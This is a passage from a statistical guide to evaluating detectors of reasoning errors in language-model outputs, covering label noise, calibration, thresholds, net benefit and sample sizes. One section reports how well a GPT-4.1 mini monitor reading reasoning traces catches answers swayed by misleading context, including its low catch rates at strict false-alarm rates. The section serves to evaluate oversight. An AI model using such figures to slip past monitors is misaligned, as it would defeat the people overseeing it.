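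It is hard to meet the requirement that a detector's error rates be equal in both populations when the target is reasoning errors. Easy and hard problems naturally give two base rates, but detectors often perform differently on them, as Skywork's PRM did on GSM8K and Omni-MATH. Two groups of users with problems of similar difficulty would be safer, provided the base rates of reasoning errors in the two groups differ enough.

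### Why related models break the independence assumption

*Conditional independence* means that once we know whether a trace contains an error, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Shared mistakes violate this assumption. Suppose that in the Hui-Walter example, half of the detector's false alarms fall on sound traces that the labels also mark as flawed. The method treats much of this agreement as evidence of real errors, so it estimates the detector's false-alarm rate at 2.4% instead of 5%, and the easy set's base rate at 12.6% instead of 10%. We can't detect the problem from the data, because six unknowns can still fit all six figures exactly.

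Language models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) lists shared training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures, as well as distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge ten times whether each of 250 answers matched a reference. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Because of this repetition, a standard latent class model overestimated the judges' accuracy. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, it always underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, by a median of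 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted never contained the value calculated from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between verdicts. On the half-right, half-wrong dataset, this raised the intervals' coverage to 90% but made them about 12 times as wide. The experiment used repeated verdicts from the same model, so it doesn't show how strongly the mistakes of different models correlate.

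Modelling the dependence doesn't fully solve the problem. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which latent class models with different assumptions about dependence all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. A team therefore can't tell from how well a model fits which assumption to believe.

### Bounds instead of one estimate

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer drop the independence assumption. Without it, the verdicts alone are consistent with any base rate from 0% to 100%, because however often the judges agree, they might all be responding to something unrelated to the truth. Assuming that flawed traces get at least as many flags as sound ones doesn't narrow this range, because both could still get the same number.

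Outside evidence about accuracy does help. If the labels call a share *L* of the traces flawed, and a separate check shows that their sensitivity is at least *a* and their specificity at least *b*, then the base rate lies between

(L + b − 1)/b and L/a,

or between 0 and 1 if these go beyond that range. In the first example, *L* is 13.5%. If the team knows only that the labels have at least 85% sensitivity and 93% specificity, the base rate is between 7.0% and 15.9%. This holds whatever mistakes the judges share. With several judges, separate accuracy figures for each work better than a count of votes. In an example with three language models labelling toxic text, they cut the width of the range roughly in half.

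These bounds concern the base rate, but similar reasoning applies to the detector's sensitivity. In the first example, suppose the team knows the labels' error rates exactly and therefore knows that there are 2,000 real errors, of which the labels caught 1,800. At most 945 of those 1,800 are among the traces the detector passed, so the detector caught at least 855 real errors. At most, it caught 1,755 of the 1,800 and all 200 that the labels missed, for a total of 1,955. Its sensitivity is therefore between 43% and 98%.

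This range is too wide for most decisions, but it shows how much the single estimate of 95% depends on the independence assumption. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements is usually a better way to narrow the range than adding another model as a judge.

### Calibration against noisy labels

Label mistakes also distort calibration, the agreement between a detector's predicted probabilities and how often errors occur. With the labels from the first example, a group of traces in which 5% contain an error will have 9.25% labelled flawed, and a group in which 90% contain one will have 81.5% labelled flawed. A perfectly calibrated detector would therefore seem to give probabilities that are too low for the first group and too high for the second, and adjusting it to match the labels would make its calibration worse.

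Hanada and Futami's correction amounts to applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to each label, with 1 for "flawed" and 0 for "sound", using the labels' own sensitivity and specificity. Here "flawed" becomes 1.12 and "sound" becomes −0.06. These values are not meaningful for a single trace, but their average over a group is an unbiased estimate of the true share of errors. In the two groups above, it again gives 5% and 90%. The correction assumes that, among traces with the same true status, the label error rates don't depend on the detector's score. That assumption fails if difficult traces tend to get both middling scores and wrong labels.

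### A sensitivity analysis for ordinary use

Most teams don't need a latent class model. They can publish the two-by-two table of verdicts and labels, recheck a random sample from each cell, and check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable assumptions. If no labels are good enough to serve as a reference standard, the FDA recommends calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

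Under independence, the correction for sensitivity is

Se = [B − (1 − b)F] / [L − (1 − b)],

where *F* is the share of traces flagged, *L* the share labelled flawed and *B* the share with both. In the first example, this is (0.08775 − 0.05 × 0.14)/(0.135 − 0.05) = 95%. The next table repeats the calculation with different values for the labels' specificity, and adds the range that is possible if the mistakes can overlap in any way. The labels' sensitivity stays at 90%.

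| Assumed specificity of the labels | Sensitivity if mistakes are independent | Sensitivity with any overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 80% | 51%–83% |
| 96% | 86% | 47%–89% |
| 95% | 95% | 43%–98% |
| 94% | 106% (impossible) | 37%–100% |

Changing the labels' specificity by one point moves the corrected estimate by 7 to 11 points, so the team needs a good estimate of that specificity or should publish the whole table. It could estimate the specificity roughly from how often independent experts disagree. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* offers a correction based on kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. But experts who make the same mistake still agree, so this method can make labels look more reliable than they are.

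The team should also work out how much the detector's errors would have to overlap with the labels' errors to overturn its claim. Suppose the team claims that the detector has at least 90% sensitivity, and believes that the labels have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the detector's misses are independent of the labels' misses, the claim fails once more than 13.5% of the detector's false alarms fall on sound traces that are wrongly labelled flawed. If the false alarms were independent of the labels' errors too, that share would be 5%.

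The experts can test this directly by rechecking a random sample of 200 traces that both the detector and the labels mark as flawed. They should expect about 15 of these to be sound (7.7%) at the point where the claim fails, compared with about five (2.6%) under independence. If they find five, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%, which rules out the overlap needed for the claim to fail. They would still need to recheck traces that both mark as sound, since the calculation assumes that the detector and the labels don't miss the same errors.

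## Set the threshold and check the calibration

When a detector outputs scores or probabilities, its sensitivity and specificity on a given set of labelled traces depend on the threshold the team chooses.

An evaluation of a score can measure three separate properties:

- **Ranking** is whether flawed traces tend to get more suspicious scores than sound ones.
- **Accuracy at a threshold** is the sensitivity and specificity that result from a particular cut-off.
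- **Calibration** is whether stated probabilities match how often errors occur. Among traces with a stated 30% probability of error, about 30% should contain one.

Suppose a detector gives every flawed trace a 2% probability of error and every sound trace 1%. It ranks the traces perfectly, and a threshold of 1.5% would separate the two groups. But the usual threshold of 50% would flag nothing, and 2% is far too low for traces that all contain errors.

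### What AUROC leaves out

Lowering the threshold for flagging a trace raises both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random flawed trace as more suspect than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

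The AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including rates that no team could tolerate. A team looking for rare errors may only ever operate at false-alarm rates below 5%, but that part of the curve contributes at most 0.05 to the total area.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added misleading statements to medical questions, such as a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion that the answer was D. A monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, then read a model's reasoning trace or final response and scored from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. Positives were cases where the model had adopted the suggested wrong answer, and negatives were its attempts at the same questions without the misleading statement.

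The monitor received either a general prompt or a guided one. The guided prompt described signs of outside influence, such as an appeal to a guideline that isn't in the case.

| Text the monitor read | Prompt | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model | General | 0.76 | 18% | 2% |
| | Guided | 0.73 | 41% | 29% |
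| Trace from gpt-oss-120b | General | 0.89 | 46% | 9% |
| | Guided | 0.95 | 78% | 65% |
| Response from GPT-5.4 | General | 0.72 | 11% | 2% |
| | Guided | 0.72 | 19% | 4% |

On the DeepSeek traces, the guided prompt had a slightly lower AUROC than the general prompt but caught over ten times as many cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 2% of traces were affected, the PPV at that false-alarm rate would be about 4% with the general prompt and 37% with the guided one. A team that chose by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse prompt for use at that false-alarm rate.

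The guided results are probably too favourable, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the guidance after studying the same data. They also set the thresholds using the clean traces in the test. The DeepSeek model had 1,142 clean traces, so its 1% threshold depends on about 11 of them, and the true false-alarm rate could be roughly 0.5% to 1.7%.

The target condition was outside influence, not faulty reasoning. When the questions contained no misleading statement, the monitor's scores barely separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.61), so the catch rates don't apply to reasoning errors. For any detector, though, AUROC can hide a large difference in sensitivity at low false-alarm rates, so evaluators should also report sensitivity at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%.

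### Choose the threshold on separate data

If a team tries many thresholds on its test cases and reports the best result, part of that result will be luck. Suppose a detector's scores are pure noise, so its balanced accuracy on new traces is 50% at any threshold. If the team tests it on 20 flawed traces and 20 sound ones and picks the best threshold, its balanced accuracy on those 40 traces will average about 59%. With 200 of each, the average falls to 53%.

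The bias is therefore small when a team picks one threshold on a large benchmark. It grows when the team picks a separate threshold for each subject, or also uses the test cases to try out prompts and ways of combining step scores.

Zheng and colleagues chose the Skywork PRMs' thresholds by F1 on GSM8K, so these models' GSM8K scores in ProcessBench are slightly optimistic, as are the averages that include them. They didn't use the other three problem sets to choose the thresholds, so the scores on those sets don't have this bias.

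*VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, which tests whether detectors can find wrong steps in reasoning about images. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) say they followed the benchmark's protocol by trying a range of thresholds for each PRM and keeping the one with the best overall "validation F1". They don't describe a separate validation set, so they may well have chosen the thresholds on the cases they report. They compared a new kind of PRM with a standard one on four base models, and the difference in F1 ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points. Both PRMs had their thresholds chosen in the same way, so the comparison is fairer than either score alone, but differences this small need testing on cases that weren't used to choose the thresholds.

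A fixed threshold avoids the problem. On the same benchmark, *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) counts a step as correct whenever the PRM gives "+" a higher probability than "−". This fixed cut-off can penalise a detector that ranks steps well but scores them all too high or too low. The paper reports that training improved a small model's macro-F1 by 16%, and some of that gain may come from moving scores to the correct side of the cut-off. Scores from the two papers aren't comparable, since only one of them tuned its thresholds.

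For MedPRMBench, Zheng, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for process reward models and fixed all prompts before testing. Critics that give only verdicts have no explicit threshold, but their prompts still affect how strict they are. Two medical models, txgemma-9b-chat and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, have nearly equal overall scores of 57.7% and 57.9%, but their detection rates differ. Txgemma-9b-chat catches 45.5% of wrong steps and flags the first wrong step in 47% of flawed chains, while HuatuoGPT-o1-8B catches 39.9% of wrong steps and flags the first in 26% of flawed chains.

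Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, properly separated the fitting data from the test data. They split ProcessBench in half at random 20 times, each time using 100 solutions from one half to fit the calibration and the cut-off, and measuring performance on the other half. The detector they tested is a language model that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. They work for FuturixAI, the company that built it.

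Fitting the threshold barely changed the detector's average F1, which was 77.0% without labels and 77.2% with 100 labels. But F1 fell from 85.8% to 81.6% on the easier problems of GSM8K and rose from 70.5% to 73.6% on the harder ones of OlympiadBench. The calibration method can't change how the detector ranks the steps, so most of these changes must come from the threshold. A team whose problems are mostly easy should choose its threshold on easy problems.

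### Measure calibration

To draw a *calibration curve*, an evaluator groups traces by the detector's predicted probability of error. The curve plots the share of traces in each group that contain an error against the group's average predicted probability. For a perfectly calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal.

Here is an invented detector that uses only three probabilities:

| Stated probability of error | Traces | Traces with an error | Actual share | Gap |
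|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 25 points |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of traces in each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an error counts as 1 and no error as 0. A trace with a stated probability of 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it contains an error and 0.81 if it doesn't. The average over all 100 traces is 0.146. Lower is better for both measures.

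There are 20 errors among the 100 traces, so someone could ignore the detector and state 20% every time. The next table compares that guess with the detector, before and after replacing its three probabilities with the actual shares:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.14 | 0.146 | 0.825 |
| Recalibrated detector | 0 | 0.114 | 0.825 |
| 20% for every trace | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |

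The constant guess has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which traces to read, so Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but refuse to rank detectors by it. The Brier score penalises the constant guess because it measures how well a detector's probabilities separate flawed traces from sound ones, as well as how well calibrated they are.

ECE is even less informative when errors are rare. At a 2% base rate, a detector that gives every trace a 0% probability of error has an ECE of only 0.02. Most traces get low scores, so they dominate the average and can hide large gaps between predicted and actual error rates among the few traces that a team might read. The calibration curve near the intended threshold matters more than the overall ECE. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the scores, so reports should state the grouping (Agnihotri and Kapoor used ten groups of equal width).

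All these measures assume correct labels, since label mistakes can make a well-calibrated detector look miscalibrated.

### Recalibrate with a small labelled sample

A common way to repair the probabilities is *Platt scaling*. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], then applies two numbers that it learns from labelled cases:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

The number *a* spreads the probabilities out or pulls them together, and *b* shifts them all up or down. As long as *a* is positive, the traces stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

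Agnihotri and Kapoor tried this on the 16,548 labelled steps in ProcessBench. They also tested an ordinary language model with the same underlying network, using its probabilities for the answer options as scores, and a PRM from the Qwen family.

| Detector | Labelled solutions used | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's detector | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
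| Ordinary language model | 0 | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |

After recalibration, the three ECEs are almost equal, although the detectors are not equally good. The Brier score and AUROC still separate them.

A constant guess is a useful baseline here too. If each of the 2,221 flawed solutions contributes one wrong step, 13.4% of the labelled steps are wrong, and giving every step a 13.4% probability of being wrong would yield a Brier score of 0.116. Before recalibration, the ordinary language model had a slightly worse Brier score than this, even though it ranked the steps well, with an AUROC of 0.94.

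The "100 labels" are whole solutions, which contain about 490 labelled steps in total. Labelling them is still little work compared with building a benchmark, but the correction may not work on other material. In a separate experiment on whole answers, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two numbers on mathematics and applied them to four other kinds of task. On all four, the fit reduced the ECE of FuturixAI's detector but increased the ordinary model's.

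Even FuturixAI's detector was poorly calibrated on code. Before recalibration, 26% of the programs it rated less than 10% likely to be wrong were wrong. Recalibrating it on mathematics lowered its expected calibration error on code only from 0.162 to 0.142, while recalibrating it on 100 labelled programs lowered the error to 0.090. A team should therefore take its calibration sample from its own traces and keep those traces out of the test set.

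### Step correctness or the chance of a right answer

Some recent PRMs also output an estimate of how reliable their scores are. Before using this estimate, a team needs to know which event its probability refers to.

Li and colleagues start from the noise in labels that come from repeated sampling. Where 12 of 16 completions reached the right answer, another 16 might have produced 10 successes or 14. Their BetaPRM therefore predicts a range of plausible success rates instead of one figure. It outputs an average, μ, and a concentration, κ, and the standard deviation of the range is

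√[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)].

With μ at 0.75, a κ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.19, and a κ of 99 gives 0.04. The range describes uncertainty about the chance of reaching the right final answer. If μ is 0.5 and the range is narrow, the PRM confidently predicts that half the completions will succeed, but this doesn't show whether the step is correct.

In the invented notebook purchase, a PRM perfectly calibrated to the chance of success would score step 3 at 3/8, or 0.375, even though the addition is correct. Reading that score as a 62.5% probability that the addition is wrong would be a serious mistake.

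The success rate also depends on which model finishes the solution. Qiao and colleagues split a PRM's error into two parts:

score − success rate of the model in use = (score − success rate of the model that made the labels) + (difference between the two models' success rates)

Even a PRM that had learned its training labels perfectly would give scores that are too high if a strong model had made the labels and a weaker one was solving the problems. A test in which a small model completed the solutions confirmed this, with scores that were too high on average.

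Their own PRM, BayesianPRM, combines several predictions for each step. It gives more weight to those that it expects to match the sampled results, then shifts some weight towards lower predictions to counter the optimism. They compared it with other PRMs by having one model, InternVL3-8B, complete partial solutions 16 times each. On average over four sets of problems with images, the results were:

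| PRM | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 |

BetaPRM was less well calibrated than the standard PRM in this test, even though it also models uncertainty. It was right 55.7% of the time when choosing the best of 16 answers, compared with 55.0% for the standard PRM. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows that worse calibration doesn't have to mean worse selection, because selection depends mainly on how a PRM ranks the answers to the same problem.

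Unlike these figures, FuturixAI's ECE of 0.011 measures calibration to step correctness, because Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the detector's probabilities with expert labels for each step. The 0.011 can't be compared directly with the 0.186, because the two detectors' probabilities refer to different events.

The evidence for BetaPRM's reliability signal is also mostly about choosing answers. Li and colleagues used it to decide when to stop generating candidates, which cut token use by 17% to 34% and slightly improved accuracy. When they used it to lower the scores of uncertain steps on VisualProcessBench, it made little difference to how well the PRM found wrong steps. A team that wants to rely on such a signal for error detection should use expert-labelled steps to check whether the PRM is clearly more accurate when reported reliability is high than when it is low. If it isn't, the signal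 doesn't help the team decide which of the PRM's judgements to trust.

### Adjust probabilities to a new base rate

A calibrated probability includes the base rate of the data behind it. Suppose a detector learned its probabilities where 60% of traces contained an error, and a team now runs it where only 3% do. The detector gives a trace a 70% probability of error. To adjust it, multiply its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

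new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

The stated odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. The base-rate odds were 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and are now 0.03/0.97 = 0.031. The new odds are 2.33 × 0.031/1.5 = 0.048, which is a probability of 4.6%.

The large drop makes sense because 70% was only slightly above the original base rate, and the trace is still only a little more suspicious than average. At the lower base rate, even a stated probability of 95% becomes 28%, and 99% becomes 67%.

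The adjustment assumes that only the proportion of flawed traces has changed. The distribution of scores among flawed traces must be the same in both settings, as must the distribution among sound traces. If the new errors are subtler, or the new sound traces contain more detours, the adjusted probabilities will be wrong. The adjustment also assumes that the original probabilities were well calibrated at the old base rate.

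Agnihotri and Kapoor give a possible example of what happens without an adjustment. They fitted their detector's calibration on mathematics answers of which 64% were wrong, then used it to score a small model's answers during training. On the full set of training problems, where errors were less common, the detector overestimated the probability of error by 4 to 6 percentage points. On a harder set, where 83% of answers were wrong, its average predicted probability of error was 72%. A change in base rate would shift the estimates in these directions, but the problems and the model writing the answers had also changed. The detector still ranked the answers in the harder set well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

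With a few hundred local labels, a team can check the adjusted probabilities directly. If errors are rare, most of those labels will be for sound traces, so the team may have to keep the old value of *a* and estimate only the shift *b*.

### Choose the threshold by its costs

A team can start with the lowest probability of error at which a trace is worth reading, called the *threshold probability*. If reading a trace costs £10 and always reveals any error, and a missed error costs £200, reading pays off when the probability of error is above 10/200 = 5%. If a missed error costs only £50, the threshold probability is 20%. Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 or balanced accuracy doesn't account for the base rate or the consequences of mistakes.

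If the detector's probabilities are well calibrated and match the current base rate, the team can flag every trace above the threshold probability. Without adjustment to the current base rate, this rule can flag traces whose true probability of error is far below the threshold. For the detector that learned its probabilities at 60% prevalence, a true probability of 5% at the new base rate corresponds to a stated probability of about 72%. A team that flagged everything with a stated probability above 5% would read traces whose true probability of error was as low as 0.1%.

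If the scores aren't calibrated, the team can compare thresholds by their *net benefit*, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced for medical prediction models in 2006:

net benefit = (true positives/*n*) − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of traces and *t* is the threshold probability. The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as caught errors. A *t* of 5% means the team would accept up to 19 false alarms to catch one error, so each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a caught error. At 20%, the team would accept up to four.

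At a 2% error rate, the hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity catches 180 errors and raises 980 false alarms per 10,000 traces. At a threshold probability of 5%, its net benefit is equivalent to catching 180 − 980/19 = 128 errors with no false alarms. Reading every trace gives 200 − 9,800/19 = −316 and reading none gives zero, so the detector is the best of the three options. At a threshold of 20%, the detector's net benefit falls to 180 − 980/4 = −65, and the team would be better off reading nothing.

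Reading only the flagged traces is better than reading every trace or none when the threshold probability is between 0.23% and 15.5%. These limits are the probabilities of an error in an unflagged trace and in a flagged one. At a lower threshold, even unflagged traces are worth reading, and at a higher one, even flagged traces aren't worth reading.

Now suppose the 90/90 result is one of three possible settings for the same detector. The table gives the net benefit of each per 10,000 traces, in caught errors:

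| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | *t* = 0.5% | *t* = 5% | *t* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 99% | 120 | 115 | **96** |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 175 | **128** | −65 |
| Lenient | 97% | 70% | **179** | 39 | −541 |
| Read every trace | – | – | 151 | −316 | −2,250 |
| Read none | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by either ProcessBench's F1 or balanced accuracy would lead to the middle setting, however harmful false alarms are relative to missed errors. The middle setting is the right choice at a threshold probability of 5%, but at 20% it is worse than having no detector, while the strict setting still helps.

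Teams rarely know exactly how the harm of a missed error compares with that of a false alarm, so they should calculate net benefit over a range of plausible threshold probabilities. The choice is easy if one setting is best, or nearly best, across the whole range. Teams should choose the setting on one set of traces and measure its net benefit on another. If staff can read only a fixed number of traces, they should read those with the highest scores, and that number determines the threshold.

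The best setting also changes as the model that writes the traces improves. At a threshold probability of 5%, the middle setting is worth using only if more than about 0.6% of traces contain an error, while the strict setting remains worth using down to about 0.09%. A team that switches to a more accurate model may therefore need a stricter setting, even if the detector's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

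## Plan the sample size and state the uncertainty

Sensitivity, specificity and net benefit are estimates from a limited number of labelled cases. The total number of cases can be a poor guide to how precise these estimates are, because only cases with an error help to measure sensitivity and only clean cases help to measure specificity.

Hard2Verify contains 158 solutions with an error and 42 without. Pandit and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 solutions and that only four of those were entirely correct. An estimate of how often a detector wrongly flags that model's correct solutions is therefore based on four cases.

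### Intervals for a proportion

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The simplest method for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language model evaluations. It works well with thousands of cases but can fail badly with few. For example, if a detector passed all four of Claude's correct solutions, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%.

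Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true scores. Even with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For four correct verdicts out of four, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%. For GPT-5's verdicts on whole solutions in Hard2Verify, it gives:

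| | Correct verdicts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 148 of 158 | 93.7% | 89% to 97% |
| Specificity | 36 of 42 | 85.7% | 72% to 93% |

The benchmark can't tell us whether GPT-5 wrongly flags one clean solution in 14 or more than one in four. (An error rate corrected with the Rogan-Gladen formula needs its own, usually wider, interval.)

### How many cases to collect

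The number of cases depends on the claim. Suppose a team wants to show that sensitivity is above a minimum *p₀*, and believes that it is really *p₁*. For an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above the minimum, it needs about

n = {[1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

cases with an error. The same formula works for specificity, with *n* counting clean cases. For a minimum sensitivity of 90%, it gives:

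| True sensitivity | Erroneous solutions needed | Random sample if 20% have errors | Random sample if 2% have errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 240 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 92% | 1,670 | 8,350 | 83,500 |

A detector that only just meets its target needs a very large sample to validate. When errors are rare, the team may need the nested or weighted samples described earlier.

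### When nothing goes wrong

A detector that raises no false alarms in a study may still raise some in use. If its false-alarm rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent clean cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit for *r*, known as the *rule of three*.

If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 clean cases, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases with no false alarms.

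Limits this low matter when a detector judges individual steps. To flag only 5% of clean 30-step solutions, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per step. Showing that the rate is this low would take around 1,750 clean steps with no false alarms, or 2,800 with one.

### Steps and solutions come in clusters

All these formulas assume independent cases, but steps from the same solution share a problem, a notation and often a mistake. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike results within a cluster are. It is 0 if two steps from the same solution are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* steps per solution, clustering multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

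1 + (m − 1)ρ

Hard2Verify averages 9.3 steps per solution. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 8.3 × 0.3 = 3.5, and its 1,860 steps would be equivalent to about 530 independent steps. Sensitivity is calculated from only the 780 wrong steps. With about five in each flawed solution, these would be equivalent to about 360 independent steps, and the margin of error on GPT-5's sensitivity per step would grow from 2.9 to 4.2 percentage points.

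The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the correlation in two benchmarks of models' ability to solve problems. It was 0.74 for grade-school mathematics questions generated from the same template, and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. The correlation between a detector's verdicts could differ from both, so a team should estimate it for its own detector in a pilot study.

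Qiu also showed that ignoring a high correlation can make confidence intervals too narrow. When 100 mathematics questions came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between samples. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

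In Miller's own example, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

### Resample whole problems

Solutions to the same problem form clusters too. Hard2Verify's 200 solutions answer only 80 problems, and a confusing problem might cause false alarms on every solution to it. The best unit for calculating uncertainty is therefore usually the problem:

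1. Draw 80 problems at random from the 80, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every solution and step that belongs to each problem drawn, as many times as the problem appears.
3. Recalculate sensitivity and specificity.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This *cluster bootstrap* accounts for both levels of clustering and does not require an estimate of ρ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, provides a version of it.

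Resampling by cluster needs a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's mathematics experiment, the method's 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With programming tasks from a single repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one cluster to resample. Qiu got better results by taking ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to 93–98% on the mathematics questions.

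The bootstrap also fails when there are no false alarms, since no resample can contain one. A cautious alternative is to apply the rule of three to the number of problems rather than the number of steps. If 3,000 clean steps come from 300 problems, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is then 1% instead of 0.1%.

When a team divides its data into tuning and test sets, it should also keep all versions of a problem in the same set. Qiu first split the mathematics templates within each difficulty level, and found that most of the original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the test set through a template at another level.

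### Compare two detectors on the same cases

Two detectors with overlapping confidence intervals may still differ clearly if they judged the same cases. Suppose detectors A and B each read the same 200 erroneous solutions, all to different problems:

| | B catches the error | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A catches the error** | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| **A misses it** | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| **Total** | 144 | 56 | 200 |

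Detector A's sensitivity is 80% and detector B's is 72%. If we treated these as results from two separate samples, the interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to +16.3 points, so we couldn't rule out that the detectors were equally sensitive.

But they agree on 168 solutions, which tell us nothing about which is better. If they were equally sensitive, each of the other 32 would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split as uneven as 24 to 8 would then occur by chance only 0.7% of the time. This is the exact version of *McNemar's test*. With *b* and *c* for the two kinds of disagreement, the standard error of the difference is

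√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which gives an interval from 2.6 to 13.4 points.

The team needs a separate table for the error-free solutions, because A may catch more errors by flagging more solutions overall. If several solutions answer the same problem, the team can resample whole problems and recalculate the difference each time.

Readers can't do this calculation from published percentages. On Hard2Verify's 42 clean solutions, GPT-5 passed 36 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 34. The two models might disagree on as few as 2 solutions or as many as 14. Evaluators should therefore publish each detector's verdict on every case.

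The number of disagreements also determines the sample size. If two detectors disagree on 16% of erroneous solutions, a study needs about 200 erroneous solutions for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference in sensitivity, and nearly 800 to detect a 4-point difference.

Comparing many detectors produces false discoveries. Pandit and colleagues tested 29, which makes 406 pairs. If all 29 were equally good, about 20 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair, including those the user might not have planned to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered formulas to more than two models.

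### Repeated runs and different prompts

A critic can flag a solution on one run and pass it on the next. Miller separates this noise from the variation between cases. If each case gets *K* runs, the variance of the average result is

(variance between cases + average variance within a case / K) / n.

Suppose a critic catches 60% of errors on every run and each of the other 40% on half of its runs, so its sensitivity is 80%. The variance in detection is 0.06 between errors and 0.10 between runs on the same error. With 200 errors, one run on each gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and five runs on each give 2.0. Labelling another 200 errors and running the critic once on all 400 would also give 2.0, but would probably cost far more. Going beyond five runs helps little, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 1.7 points.

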